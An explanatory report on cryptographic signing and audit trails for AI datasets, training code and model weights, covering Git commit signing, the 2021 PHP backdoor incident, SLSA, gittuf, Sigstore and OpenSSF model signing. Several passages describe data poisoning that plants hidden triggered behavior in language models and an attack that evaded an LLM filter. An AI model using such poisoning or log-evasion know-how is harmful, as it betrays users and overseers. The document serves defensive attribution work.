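# Signing Changes to AI Datasets and Models: Tracing Each Change to the Person Who Made It

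## What a signed change proves about the person who made it

When an organization requires signed changes, everyone who alters a dataset, program or AI model attaches a digital signature using a key that belongs to them alone. The organization keeps the signed changes in an audit trail, a time-ordered record that nobody can rewrite unnoticed. Programmers already sign changes to source code, and an AI developer could require the same for training data, training code, model weights and system prompts (the standing instructions a deployed model receives). In principle, the developer could then trace a harmful change to the person who made it, which may deter sabotage.

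Suppose a company releases a coding model, and a few weeks later customers find that it writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in their files. Investigators compare the training data with a backup and discover that somebody altered 250 documents before training began. This is data poisoning, in which an attacker adds or alters training data to make the resulting model misbehave in a way the attacker wants. 250 documents can be enough. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite an experiment in which that many planted hidden behavior in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The audit trail has an entry for the alteration, and its signature matches the key of an engineer named Ana. The company wants to know whether Ana altered the documents.

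### From Ana's laptop to the audit trail

When someone edits the dataset from Ana's laptop, the signing program writes a short record of which documents changed, in which dataset, and why, then computes the record's hash. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. The common SHA-256 function returns 32 bytes whether the file holds one line or a terabyte. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), a US government standard from NIST, requires that nobody be able to find a file that produces a hash chosen in advance, or find two different files with the same hash. The second requirement matters for training data because an attacker who could make two such files could get a harmless document approved and later replace it with a poisoned one, and every recorded hash would still match.

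The next step is to sign the hash. Ana has a pair of keys, which are large, mathematically related numbers. She keeps the private key secret, and anyone may have the public key. A digital signature is a value computed from the hash with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check it. RSA is one of the three methods NIST approves. As a small example, suppose the public key is (33, 3), the private key is (33, 7), and the hash of the change record is 4. The laptop raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. To check it, anyone can raise 16 to the 3rd power and divide by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the same as the hash. If somebody altered the record so that its hash became 5, the two numbers would differ and the check would fail. A key this small is insecure because anyone who factors 33 into 3 times 11 can work out the private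 7. Real keys use numbers of 2,048 bits or more, and the scheme is safe as long as nobody can factor them.

A signature on a single change, made with the key assigned to whoever made the change, is an actor signature. The arithmetic shows only that the signer had the private key of a certain pair, not that the signer was Ana. As NIST points out, anyone can generate a pair, sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. A certificate is a file meant to connect the key to Ana. In it, a certification authority, a party that both sides trust, states that the public key belongs to her and signs the statement. Inside a company, the authority will usually be the security department. NIST therefore separates verification, which is the arithmetic, from validation, which adds evidence about the owner. Barker's *Recommendation for Obtaining Assurances for Digital Signature Applications*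 lists four such assurances. Two are mathematical, and the other two are that the owner possesses the private key and that the owner is who the certificate says.

The entry also needs a date that its author cannot choose. Otherwise a thief who stole Ana's key in June could sign something in July and date it March. The standard solution goes back to *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991), which proposed that a client send only the hash of a document to a timestamping service. The service adds the date and time, signs the result and sends it back. It never sees the document and need not store anything. The stamp is evidence that the document existed by that date, but Ana or anyone else may have written it long before.

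Months later, an investigator recomputes the hash from the stored record and checks Ana's signature against it. She also checks the timestamp, the authority's signature on the certificate, and whether the certificate was valid at the stamped time. If every check passes, she knows that someone with access to Ana's private key signed this exact record no later than the stamped time.

### Chains and trees of hashes

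All this protects a single entry, but it does not stop an administrator from deleting the entry or a timestamping service from colluding with a client to stamp a false date. To address this, Haber and Stornetta linked the stamps in a hash chain, in which every entry contains a hash of what came before it. To backdate a document, someone would have to insert it into a sequence whose later links other clients already hold. They observed that the only remaining fraud is to fabricate a chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.

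The defense depends on those other clients, because an administrator who controls the only copy can change an entry and quickly recompute every later hash. Someone outside must therefore hold a recent link. The company Surety has run a chain on Haber and Stornetta's principle since 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) shows its current hash printed in the New York Times in 2018. Public transparency logs now do a similar job online. Haber and Stornetta also described a scheme with no central service, in which *k* users, chosen at random using the document's hash, each sign the time. If one user in ten is corrupt and *k* is 10, a forger must try about ten billion documents to get one for which all ten chosen users are corrupt.

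*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a way to protect existing log entries if an attacker takes over the computer that writes them. The computer authenticates each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old one. Because the hash cannot be reversed, an attacker who takes over after entry 1,000 finds the key for entry 1,001 but cannot compute the earlier keys, so he cannot forge the entries that record how he got in. He can delete them, but a trusted computer that holds the starting key will detect the gap when it next reads the log. The attacker also controls what the computer logs after the takeover.

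Chains have a practical drawback, which is that checking one entry can mean reading all the entries around it. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this. It is a tree of hashes whose single top hash, the root, depends on every item in the collection. Take a dataset of eight files. Hash each file to get h1 to h8, hash the results in pairs, and repeat until one is left:

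```
                       root*
               /                 \
          h1234                   h5678*
         /     \                 /      \
      h12       h34          h56*        h78
     /   \     /   \        /   \       /   \
   h1    h2  h3    h4     h5    h6*   h7    h8
```

If somebody edits file 6, the four hashes marked with an asterisk change and the other eleven stay the same. An investigator with the old and new trees can find the edit by working down from the root. The roots differ, so she compares the hashes of the two halves. The left halves match, so she follows the right half down to h56 and then h6. The same structure gives a short proof that a file belongs to the dataset. For file 6, the company provides the file along with h5, h78 and h1234. Anyone can then hash the file, combine the result with those three hashes in order, and check whether the final hash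 matches the published root.

A proof for one file among eight takes three hashes because doubling 1 three times gives 8. Doubling it 30 times gives about 1.07 billion, so a proof for one document among a billion takes about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each. If the company has kept both trees, it can find all 250 altered documents among a billion with fewer than 15,000 comparisons, because at most 250 branches differ at each of the 30 levels and each has two children to compare.

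Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) applied such trees to timestamps. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, adapted them to growing logs whose operator nobody trusts. The operator must be able to prove on demand that a given event is in the log and that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged. For a log of 80 million events, their prototype produced a proof of about 3 kilobytes, where a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. It handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, so processing load is hardly a reason for an AI company not to use such a log. But somebody has to ask for the proofs. If no auditor ever compares today's root with last month's, an operator can rewrite the log undetected.

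### The five conditions

Say the investigators have done all of this and every check succeeds. Before they can read the signature as evidence about Ana, five conditions must hold:

1. Every change is in the record.
2. The signature is valid.
3. The key is bound to a real person.
4. Only that person used the key.
5. That person knew what the change did.

Cryptography establishes condition 2 directly, but only while the signature scheme remains secure. An investigation may begin years after the change, and if the scheme has been broken by then, anyone can produce Ana's signature on anything. NIST does not expect the methods in its 2023 standard to withstand a large quantum computer. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the schemes, but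 they excluded NIST's post-quantum standards and said they would move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. They described no immediate threat to the public. Newer schemes can also fail. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Old records can be protected by timestamping them again under a sound scheme before the old one breaks, as Haber and Stornetta had already worked out. A later reader can then see that the signature dates from a time when only a holder of the key could have made it.

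Cryptography helps with condition 1, the complete record. Chains and trees expose an entry that somebody altered or removed, but not a change that was never recorded. An insider, someone with legitimate access to the system they harm, might edit the files directly in storage. To catch this, the company can recompute the dataset's root just before training and refuse to start unless it matches the latest signed entry. Banerjee and Aarne recommend a similar check, periodic re-hashing of training data. A mismatch shows that somebody made an unrecorded change, but not who made it.

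Routinely timestamping every record protects against a later cover-up, but not against a poisoner. Haber and Stornetta argued that the practice protects a company's business documents because, by the time anyone learns which ones are incriminating, it is too late to doctor them. A poisoner, however, knows from the start which 250 documents will matter and can give them innocent-looking entries when adding them.

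Condition 3 depends on identity binding, the evidence that links a key to an account and the account to a particular person. A certificate is only as reliable as the identity check done before it was issued. It may not name a person at all, because NIST's definition of a signer includes organizations, devices and processes. If the key belongs to a build pipeline, the automated system that turns source code or data into a released program or model, the signature identifies the pipeline, which dozens of engineers can start.

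Condition 4, sole use, is an assumption of the mathematics, and whether it holds depends on how people and computers handle the private key. NIST warns that if a trusted party generates the key pair on the owner's behalf, that party must be trusted not to masquerade as the owner. Many companies issue keys to staff this way. Whoever ran the issuing system could then have signed as Ana, and no test on the signature could distinguish it from one she made herself.

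Condition 5 concerns Ana's state of mind. She may have imported a batch of web pages that a stranger had poisoned, or run a cleaning script that a colleague wrote. Reading the documents first might not have revealed the poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model used as a filter failed to identify the poisoned samples even when given an exact description of how the attack worked. An engineer could sign such data in good faith, and her signature would look the same as a saboteur's.

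### Integrity, attribution, accountability and deterrence

People who recommend signing often promise several benefits at once, but these benefits require different conditions. Integrity means that data or a model is free of secret or unauthorized changes. Hashes are enough to check this against a trusted reference, without anyone's name. Attribution means connecting a change to whoever made it. This requires conditions 2, 3 and 4, and also condition 1 if investigators want to rule out a later change by someone else.

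Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, designed a log for AI development in which each event has a field for the actor, a link to the previous event's hash and an optional signature. Without a signature, the chain can show that nobody has changed the name in the actor field since the entry was written, but not that the named person wrote it. The trail also cannot show that a particular change, such as adding 250 documents to a dataset, caused a model to write insecure code. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that it gives the order of events and that people still have to work out the causes.

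Accountability requires more than a name. According to Ojewale and colleagues, it requires identifiable people, a body that can question them and hold them responsible (an internal review, a regulator, a court), and the possibility of consequences. They say all of this depends on records that make actions and reasons traceable. Condition 5 matters here because what Ana deserves depends on what she knew. Rank matters too. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior executives can often override security controls and influence the reviews that would examine them, and even a perfect signature from a chief executive's key achieves little if nobody can ask the chief executive about it. Deterrence depends on what a person believes, before acting, about the chance of being caught, and that belief may be quite wrong.

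Unlike any of these, two-person approval can stop a bad change from going in, because a change takes effect only after someone other than its author has approved it. Haber and Stornetta mention a paper version, in which businesses pass records through more than one person so that one can notice another's tampering. Banerjee and Aarne want the rule to cover changes to datasets, updates to the filters that screen them, and the release of models. If the author and the approver both sign, a thief needs both signing keys, and a saboteur needs an accomplice or a careless reviewer. Careless reviews are not rare, and they are more likely when a change touches ten thousand documents.

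### Non-repudiation and the stolen key

When the investigators come to Ana, she says that someone must have stolen her key. Cryptographers use the term "non-repudiation" for the claim that a signer cannot later deny having signed, which seems to rule out her reply. An earlier edition of NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, in force until 2009, stated that the signatory "cannot, at a later time, repudiate the signature". The 2023 edition softened this to "cannot easily repudiate".

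Lawyers had objected to the term "non-repudiation" long before. McCullagh and Caelli (2000), in *Non-repudiation in the digital environment*, pointed out that in common law a person can always deny a signature, and whoever relies on it must then prove it genuine. Under the technical usage, once a signature passes the mathematical check, the key's owner has to prove that somebody else used the key, which may be impossible even when it is true. Someone signing on paper controls the whole act and can have a witness in the room, whereas someone signing digitally has to trust a computer. McCullagh and Caelli described a virus that searches a disk for the file where a popular encryption program keeps private keys, sends the file away and erases its own traces. Malware can also misuse a key without taking it, by getting the signing program to sign a document other than the one on the screen. *The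 Myth of Non-Repudiation* (2012), in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, traced the word's appeal to engineers and to the marketing staff of signature vendors.

So Ana's reply is plausible, but how plausible depends on facts outside the signature, such as how she stored her private key. If it was in an ordinary file on a laptop, any program running under her account could have copied it. If it was in a hardware device that never releases the key and requires a touch for each signature, remote theft is much less plausible. The remaining explanations are that malware waited for her touch, a colleague borrowed the device, or Ana signed the change herself. Honest engineers have as much reason as their employer to want such a device, because it makes their keys harder to steal.

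An employer might not weigh all that as a court would. In *non-repudiation, was Re: crypto flaw in secure mail standards*, a 2001 message to a cryptography mailing list, a lawyer who had worked on a digital signature product reported that litigators had almost no interest in non-repudiation. The lawyer thought it might work in an in-house dispute system, where nobody expects fairness and one party can impose the rules, even if it later turned out that someone in IT had stolen the keys from a backup tape. A company investigating its own staff is in much the same position. It issued the keys and runs the log, and it can dismiss Ana over a signature that she would have had a fair chance of contesting in court.

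## Forged author names in the PHP code repository, 2021, and signed commits

In March 2021, someone put a backdoor into the source code of PHP, a programming language used by many of the world's websites, and attached the names of two lead developers to the changes. PHP's developers used Git, the standard tool for recording code changes. In Git, a developer saves a set of changes as a commit, with an author's name, a date and a message. The developer then pushes the commit to a shared repository. PHP's developers kept their main repository on their own server, git.php.net.

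The first commit bore the name of Rasmus Lerdorf, who created PHP, and had the message "[skip-ci] Fix typo". PHP.Watch's *git.php.net server compromised, move to GitHub, and delayed updates* (2021) interprets the message as an attempt to make the commit look trivial. The code would have let anyone run their own programs on a website by sending a request whose browser-identification field began with "zerodium". PHP maintainer Nikita Popov, quoted by DevStyler, said the code was found within a couple of hours during routine review of new commits. Popov removed it and, assuming that someone had taken over Lerdorf's account, revoked the account's access. About twelve hours after the first push, someone pushed the code again under Popov's name. The project removed it again, and TechSpot (2021) reported that neither commit had reached production.

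Popov then searched the logs of gitolite, the program that controlled who could push. The logs had entries for the neighboring commits but none for the two malicious ones, which suggested that the attacker had broken into the server and bypassed gitolite. In a message to PHP's developers, Popov (2021) wrote that everything pointed to a compromise of the server rather than an individual account. The project would stop running its own Git server and move to the code-hosting site GitHub, where anyone with write access to PHP would need two-factor authentication.

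Little more than a week later, on April 6, Popov said that the team no longer believed the server had been compromised and now suspected a leak of the project's user database, according to The Daily Swig's *More details released about the incident, though the attacker remains unidentified*. Popov had not known that the server also accepted pushes over the web with a username and password, without passing them through gitolite. The web server's log listed both pushes. The attacker had tried a few usernames and got in as soon as one was right, first as "rasmus" and then as "nikic", Popov's username. This suggests that the attacker already had the passwords, although it is odd that someone with a stolen user database would have to guess usernames. The system that held the passwords ran very old software and stored them in a weak format. The project rebuilt it, reset all passwords and began storing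 them in a stronger format.

PHP had two records of who made the changes, and both pointed to innocent people. The author names were forged, and the login records correctly showed which two accounts were used, but a stranger was using them. Popov later conceded that cutting off Lerdorf's access had made no sense given the evidence at the time, because anyone who could push changes could have typed Lerdorf's name as the author.

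*Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security* (Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues, 2025) still gives the withdrawn explanation that the hosting platform was compromised, as does the current threat table of SLSA, a public standard for software supply chain security. An attacker who controlled the server could have switched off a check for signed commits. But a leaked password database contains no private signing keys, so a server that rejected unsigned commits would have stopped this attacker, provided that a password was not enough to register a new key.

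### What a signed commit covers

Git takes the author's name and email address from a settings file that each developer fills in. Nothing in Git checks them. If Ana, the engineer from the earlier example, signs a commit, it looks roughly like this:

```
tree        5be1...                   hash covering every file
parent      c07d...                   hash of the previous commit
author      Ana <ana@example.com>     free text, plus a date
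committer   Ana <ana@example.com>     free text, plus a date
gpgsig      (the signature)

Remove duplicate pages
```

A commit's author line gives the person who wrote the change, and its committer line gives the person who put it into this commit. Neither line shows who pushed it. Ginesin (2026) explains in *Git Hash Chain Malleability* that the signature covers the whole commit except the signature itself. Git then inserts the signature and hashes the result to get the commit's identifier. An outsider can sometimes re-encode a valid signature, giving the same content a second identifier, so a search for a malicious commit should match its content as well as its identifier.

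Because of the tree and parent hashes, Ana's signature covers more than her own changes. It covers every file in the project and, indirectly, its entire earlier history. If a colleague poisoned a file last week, her signature today covers that file too, so an investigator has to compare each commit with its parent to see who introduced what. The signature also protects the author line from later editing, but it doesn't prove that the line is true. Ana could type Lerdorf's name there and sign with her own key, and the commit would pass the mathematical check, so somebody also has to check that the key belongs to the person named.

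On GitHub, that comparison depends on a list of public keys in each user's account. The PHP Wiki's *Commit signing* instructs developers to create a key and paste the public half into their GitHub settings. According to GitHub's *Displaying verification statuses for all of your commits*, the site marks a signed commit "Verified" if it can verify the signature and "Unverified" if it cannot. By default, an unsigned commit gets no mark, so a forgery like the ones at PHP would carry no warning. Users can turn on "vigilant mode", which gives every commit in their name a status.

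Combining changes on the website can remove the author's signature. Developers usually propose a change as a pull request, which others can review before it enters the main code. There are three common ways to accept one:

- **Merging** keeps the original commits and their signatures and adds a new commit that joins them to the main code. GitHub signs the new one with its own key.
- **Squashing** combines several commits into one. The old signatures do not fit the new commit, and GitHub signs it instead.
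- **Rebasing** replays the commits on top of newer work, which changes their parents and therefore invalidates their signatures. GitHub's *About commit signature verification* says that the site cannot re-sign them, because it did not truly create them and does not have the developer's private key.

A developer can keep a personal signature on rebased work by rebasing on their own computer and signing again. An AI company that wants its training code signed by the people who wrote it would have to require this or allow only merges, because a squashed commit can be marked "Verified" without a signature from the person who wrote it.

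### What PHP's developers thought signing would prevent

On the day of the announcement in 2021, several developers urged PHP to require signed commits, and Lerdorf agreed that the main repository should. The project still had no such rule three years later, when Rethans (2024) proposed it again in *Requiring GPG Commit Signing*. One participant, Rowan Tommins, had thought the rule was already in force.

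Most replies were in favor, but the developer Ilija Tovilo struggled to see which attack signing commits would prevent. Someone who takes over a GitHub account can edit files on the website, and GitHub will sign the result. They can also add their own key to the account, and commits signed with it will appear as verified. And if a developer uses the same SSH key to push and to sign, anyone who steals it can do both. Another developer, Andreas Heigl, added that a signature reliably connects a commit only to a GitHub account, not to a person.

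Tommins replied that signing limits the damage. Without it, an attacker with any one account can write commits in anyone's name, so the project has to audit everyone's commits. If commits must be signed, an attacker who steals a key can commit only as its owner, and investigators can search for every commit signed with that key. Jakub Zelenka thought knowing which account to shut off would be even more useful. Tovilo accepted both points.

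### Rules that have to accompany signatures

Tovilo's examples all rely on weak control over keys. *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) describes how the package manager GNU Guix addresses one of them by keeping its list of authorized keys in the repository. Guix checks each commit against the list in the previous commit, so an intruder cannot use a new key to sign the commit that adds it. Keeping a separate signing key on a hardware device that requires a touch would address another, because copying the key used for pushing would no longer be enough to sign commits.

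Keys also have to stop working when someone leaves or loses a laptop. GPG keys, the older and more complex kind, can expire or be revoked, and GitHub notes that plain SSH keys lack this feature. Tommins found in 2021 that anyone with a GPG primary key and its passphrase can change the expiry date, so the benefit comes mainly from keeping that key offline and issuing short-lived subkeys from it. Revoking a key also raises the question of how to treat legitimate work it signed earlier. Since 2024, according to GitHub's *Persistent commit signature verification is generally available* (2024), the site has checked a signature once, at the push, and kept the "Verified" mark even if the owner later revokes the key or leaves. This preserves the record of old work, but it also keeps the mark on anything a thief signed before the owner noticed. An investigator therefore has to compare the recorded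 verification time with the time of the theft.

Other rules apply to the branch, a named line of development such as "main". A protected branch accepts only changes that meet set conditions, such as a valid signature, passing tests or a second person's approval. It can also block a force push, which replaces existing history with a different version. In 2021 some of PHP's developers wanted every change to go through a pull request. Others said this was excessive for typo fixes and would hinder fixes that had to go into several PHP versions at once, and one of them preferred requiring signatures on direct pushes.

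SLSA has turned such rules into a ladder. Its version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) released in November of that year, added a Source Track to the existing track for building programs. SLSA's *Source* defines four levels:

| Level | Main requirement | Identity and review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the source in a version control system | No attestation about who made a change |
| 2 | Preserve the full history and issue an attestation for each new version | The attestation gives the person, the time and the controls in force |
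| 3 | Enforce the organization's own rules on protected branches without gaps | Evidence shows that the rules applied to each change |
| 4 | Have two trusted people agree to every change on a protected branch | Author and reviewer must differ, or two trusted people must review an outsider's change |

Starting at Level 2, a branch may only move forward from its current state, which rules out force pushes. At Level 4, the approval must cover the final version, so an author cannot get a harmless draft approved and then add to it. But an organization may permanently exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates dependencies, as long as no single person can influence its identity or code.

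No SLSA level requires the people involved in a change to sign it. The hosting platform must authenticate people and document how it does so, but an ordinary account or a company login is enough. SLSA only recommends attributing activity to authenticated identities. A Level 4 attestation about Ana may therefore be only the platform's statement that her account made the change and another account approved it. Defenses against phishing and stolen access tokens are listed for future versions of SLSA. PHP's attacker had working passwords, so most of Level 4's protection against someone like that would come from the need for a second account.

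### Checking the hosting site with gittuf

These rules all depend on the hosting site to enforce them and report honestly. Yelgundhalli and colleagues point out that one privileged user can turn off a rule, push a forbidden change and turn the rule back on. Signed commits do not fully prevent tampering by the site either. A branch is only a pointer to its latest commit, and Git does not sign the pointer. *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026) describes how a hostile server can move the pointer back to an older commit, perhaps one with a known security hole, and everyone who downloads the branch will still see a valid signature.

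Yelgundhalli and colleagues built gittuf to let users check both the rules and the pointers themselves. The repository's owners sign a policy that lists the authorized keys and the branches and folders each may change. They can require, for example, two of three owners to sign any new policy. When a developer pushes, gittuf adds an entry signed with the developer's key to a hash chain inside the repository. The entry records which branch now points to which commit. This gives the investigator a signed record of the push, which Git itself does not keep. For two-person approval, the approver signs a statement listing the branch, its current commit and the hash of the files that should result, so nobody can reuse the approval for another change. Every developer's copy of gittuf checks new entries against the policy that applied at the time. Revoking a key leaves its earlier signatures valid.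 One honest developer with push access is enough to detect and reverse a violation.

In tests on two large projects, gittuf added modest overhead. It increased the packed size of Git's own repository from 273 to 283 megabytes, or 3.6 percent, and that of Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, by 1.5 percent. Checking ten pushes took 0.7 seconds for Git and 2.9 seconds for Kubernetes, which was slower because its test policy had 30 folder rules and more than 2,400 keys. Checking a thousand Kubernetes pushes took almost seven minutes, compared with 22 seconds when gittuf checked only the branch rule.

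Yelgundhalli and colleagues list PHP among seven past attacks that gittuf's design would have stopped. They rely on an explanation of the attack that was later withdrawn, but their conclusion also holds for stolen passwords, because the attacker would still have had no authorized key to sign the log entry. Gittuf protects a project fully only if all its developers use it. Enough owners could still conspire to weaken the policy, though everyone would see the new policy. Bloomberg was testing gittuf when the paper appeared, and OpenSSF later promoted it to the second stage of its program for open-source security projects (*From Sandbox to Incubating*).

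### How many commits carry a personal signature

Signatures are common in public code, but few authors have a signing key of their own. Mockus (2026), in *Claimed or Attested?*, scanned almost 5.9 billion commits and found signatures on 17.59 percent. Many of these signatures come from hosting sites. GitHub's web key appears with 30.4 million author names, and that key and one other platform key account for 95.9 percent of all pairings between a key and a name. After grouping names that seemed to belong to the same person, Mockus counted 62.6 million authors. Of these, 49.0 percent had no signed commits, 50.3 percent had only platform-signed commits, and 0.74 percent had their own key.

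Even a personal key may have more than one user, so an investigator could not assume sole use from the key alone. Mockus found 86,929 keys that had signed under exactly two author names. For about 23,000 of them, or 27 percent, the names and email addresses had nothing in common, and Mockus concluded that two people were sharing a key. Some may instead be one person with a pseudonym, which would look the same in the data.

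Mockus counted these signatures but did not verify them, which would require the public keys. In a random sample of 398 personal keys, only 78 were available from a large public key server, and 39 of those, about one in ten of the whole sample, listed an email address that matched the commit's author. GitHub has its users' keys and can verify many more signatures, but outsiders often can't get the keys they need.

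Sharma (2025), in *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub*, followed 60 projects over five years, including machine-learning packages, and found that developers of security software were much more careful about signing than the others. When the automation project Ansible made signatures compulsory, the rule broke an automated step in one of its releases. OpenBao's *Signed commits* proposes dropping the requirement for casual contributors and keeping it for maintainers. After Dawson (2026), in *Requiring signed commits?*, suggested a rule for the mapping program QGIS, a look through the project's recent history indicated that only a minority of developers had signing set up. An AI company can require signatures more easily, because it can issue keys and configured laptops to its staff and has few casual contributors who might be put off.

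### Datasets outside Git

Git handles training code and system prompts well because they are text, but datasets and model weights are often too large for it. Mockus's release, for example, has its code on GitHub and several gigabytes of data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models that accepts larger files. When a company splits a project this way, Git may hold only a pointer, a short text file with the data's location and hash.

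If someone alters 250 documents in Ana's dataset, Git shows a single changed line, where a new hash replaces the old one. Ana's signature covers only that line, so the data still needs the hash check before training described earlier. If the pointer gives just a location, such as a folder called "latest", anyone with access to the storage can swap the files without changing the signed commit. The only evidence of who did it would be the storage service's login records, the same kind of records in which Lerdorf's and Popov's names appeared.

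An investigator can attribute an edit to the wrong person even when the hash is correct. If a colleague edits a document in storage shortly before Ana's computer calculates the hash, her signature covers the colleague's edit. To trace each edit to the person who made it, the company would need a signed entry for each write to storage as well as for each new pointer.

Two-person approval is also weaker when the reviewer sees only one string of characters replacing another. SLSA requires platforms to display changes readably for plain text but only recommends it for other files. With a Merkle tree, the company could show the reviewer the 250 altered documents instead, if it keeps the old version and not just its hashes. SLSA allows a company to delete data when it must for legal or privacy reasons, and recommends that it log the removal and require an administrator and a second trusted person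 to carry it out.

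## Signing models and datasets: OpenSSF Model Signing, Atlas and Sentry

Git handles very large files badly, so developers sign model weights and datasets with other tools. Most of these build on Sigstore, a free software signing service that Google, Red Hat, GitHub and others support. Sigstore lets people sign with an account they already have, so they don't have to manage a private key.

### How Sigstore signs a file

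Suppose Ana wants to sign a finished dataset. According to Sigstore's *Overview*, it works like this:

1. Ana's signing program creates a new pair of keys in memory.
2. Ana logs in to an account at a provider such as Google or GitHub. The provider gives the program a token, a signed statement that she controls the account.
3. The program sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certification authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the key to Ana's email address.
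4. The program signs the dataset's hash and discards the private key.
5. The program sends the hash, signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. Rekor adds them as an entry and returns a proof that the entry is there.

The certificate typically lasts only ten minutes (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025, *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*). Ana publishes the signature, certificate and proof next to the dataset in a small file called a bundle. Anyone who downloads the dataset can then check the signature, Fulcio's signature on the certificate, and the log proof. They must also check that the certificate names the person they expected, because a stranger's signature would pass all the other checks.

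This helps with condition 4, sole use, because no private key is stored on a laptop for months where a thief could copy it. But sole use now depends on the login. Sigstore's *Security model* explains that Fulcio accepts a valid token as sufficient proof of identity, so a thief who steals Ana's token can get a certificate in her name. Whoever runs the login system, usually the IT department in a company, can also get one, and is therefore in the same position as the key issuer in NIST's warning about masquerading.

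### Proofs about the log, and people to watch it

An inclusion proof shows that Rekor contains Ana's entry. It works like the earlier proof for file 6, in which a few hashes led from the file to the root. Auditors also need a consistency proof, which shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the log had six entries in May and eight in June, labeled as in the earlier tree. An auditor who kept the May root asks for h1234, h56 and h78. She combines h1234 with h56 to get the May root. Then she combines h56 with h78, and combines h1234 with the result to get the June root. If the operator had altered any of the first six entries between May and June, no three hashes would produce both roots.

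These proofs are of little use if the operator shows Ana one version of the log and everyone else another. The usual defense is for outside parties, called witnesses, to check that each new root extends the previous one and then sign it. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a redesigned log and said witnessing was planned, and NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* lists witnessing among the new log's features.

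A log can be consistent and still contain an entry that a thief made in Ana's name, so somebody has to look for unexpected entries. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) notes that an intruder may be able to hide other traces of a malicious release but cannot remove the log entry. The idea of checking a log for unexpected entries comes from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs where website owners can search for certificates they never requested. Its developers created it after a hacker broke into the certification authority DigiNotar in 2011.

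Fulcio also publishes every certificate it issues in such a log, but relies on users to monitor it. Sigstore warns that misbehavior by Fulcio or Rekor might go undetected if no third party monitors the logs. A free program, rekor-monitor, checks the log's consistency and searches it for a given identity. Sigstore's *Using rekor-monitor to Scan Your Transparency Logs* suggests using it after a suspected account theft to find out what the thief signed and when. Sigstore's *Rekor* says the identity search is a work in progress and supports only some kinds of identity and entry.

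Monitoring could also help Ana if someone accuses her. If she gets an alert about an entry she did not make and reports it the same afternoon, her denial is more believable than if she first denies making the entry two months later, when investigators question her.

### OpenSSF Model Signing

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released the first stable version of its model-signing tool in April 2025. It later made the tool's signature format a standard. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, describes the standard.

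A model is usually a folder that contains several files of weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads. If a developer signed each file separately, someone could combine genuine weights with an outdated configuration and every signature would still be valid. The tool therefore hashes all the files, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest:

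```
Manifest
  config.json        41c0...
  tokenizer.json     9be7...
  weights-1-of-2     d25a...
  weights-2-of-2     07f3...
Signature over the whole manifest
Certificate or public key
Log proof (with Sigstore only)
```

All of this goes into a separate bundle, so the model stays unchanged. To verify the model, a user hashes its files again and compares the results with the manifest. The signer can use a Sigstore login, a certificate from the company's own certificate authority, a self-signed certificate, or a bare key, which comes with no evidence of whose it is.

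Meiklejohn and colleagues measured how long signing takes. Their program splits large files into 1-gigabyte chunks and hashes many chunks at once. These times come from a server with 128 virtual processors and 240 gigabytes of memory:

| Model | Size | Time to hash and sign |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-7b | 48 GB | 2.2 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 263 GB | 168 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276 GB | 32 minutes |

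Hashing takes much longer once a model no longer fits in memory, because the server must then read it from disk. Signing itself took about half a second. For a 1-terabyte file, hashing took 13 minutes and saving the file took 69, so hashing added 19 percent to the saving time. That is a small delay when releasing a model, but a user has to hash a very large model again each time they check it.

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, it signs each model just before publication, and users check the signature with the company's public certificate. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, in which the site automatically signed each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity. Meiklejohn and colleagues report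 that fewer than 2 percent of models on Hugging Face used that site's optional signatures, so automatic signing could matter a good deal.

The signature in the Kaggle design shows which account uploaded the model. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention that researchers found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens in 2023. If a site signs whatever a logged-in account uploads, it will also sign uploads from someone who has stolen a working token.

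### Support for datasets

Support for signing is less developed for datasets than for models. The launch announcement, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), named dataset signatures as the next step. The standard allows a manifest to include datasets, and a talk at the scientific computing conference SciPy (2025) presented a way to cover models and datasets in a single manifest. But in 2026 the package description for *model-signing 1.1.1* still presented the tool as a way to sign models, as does OpenSSF's project page.

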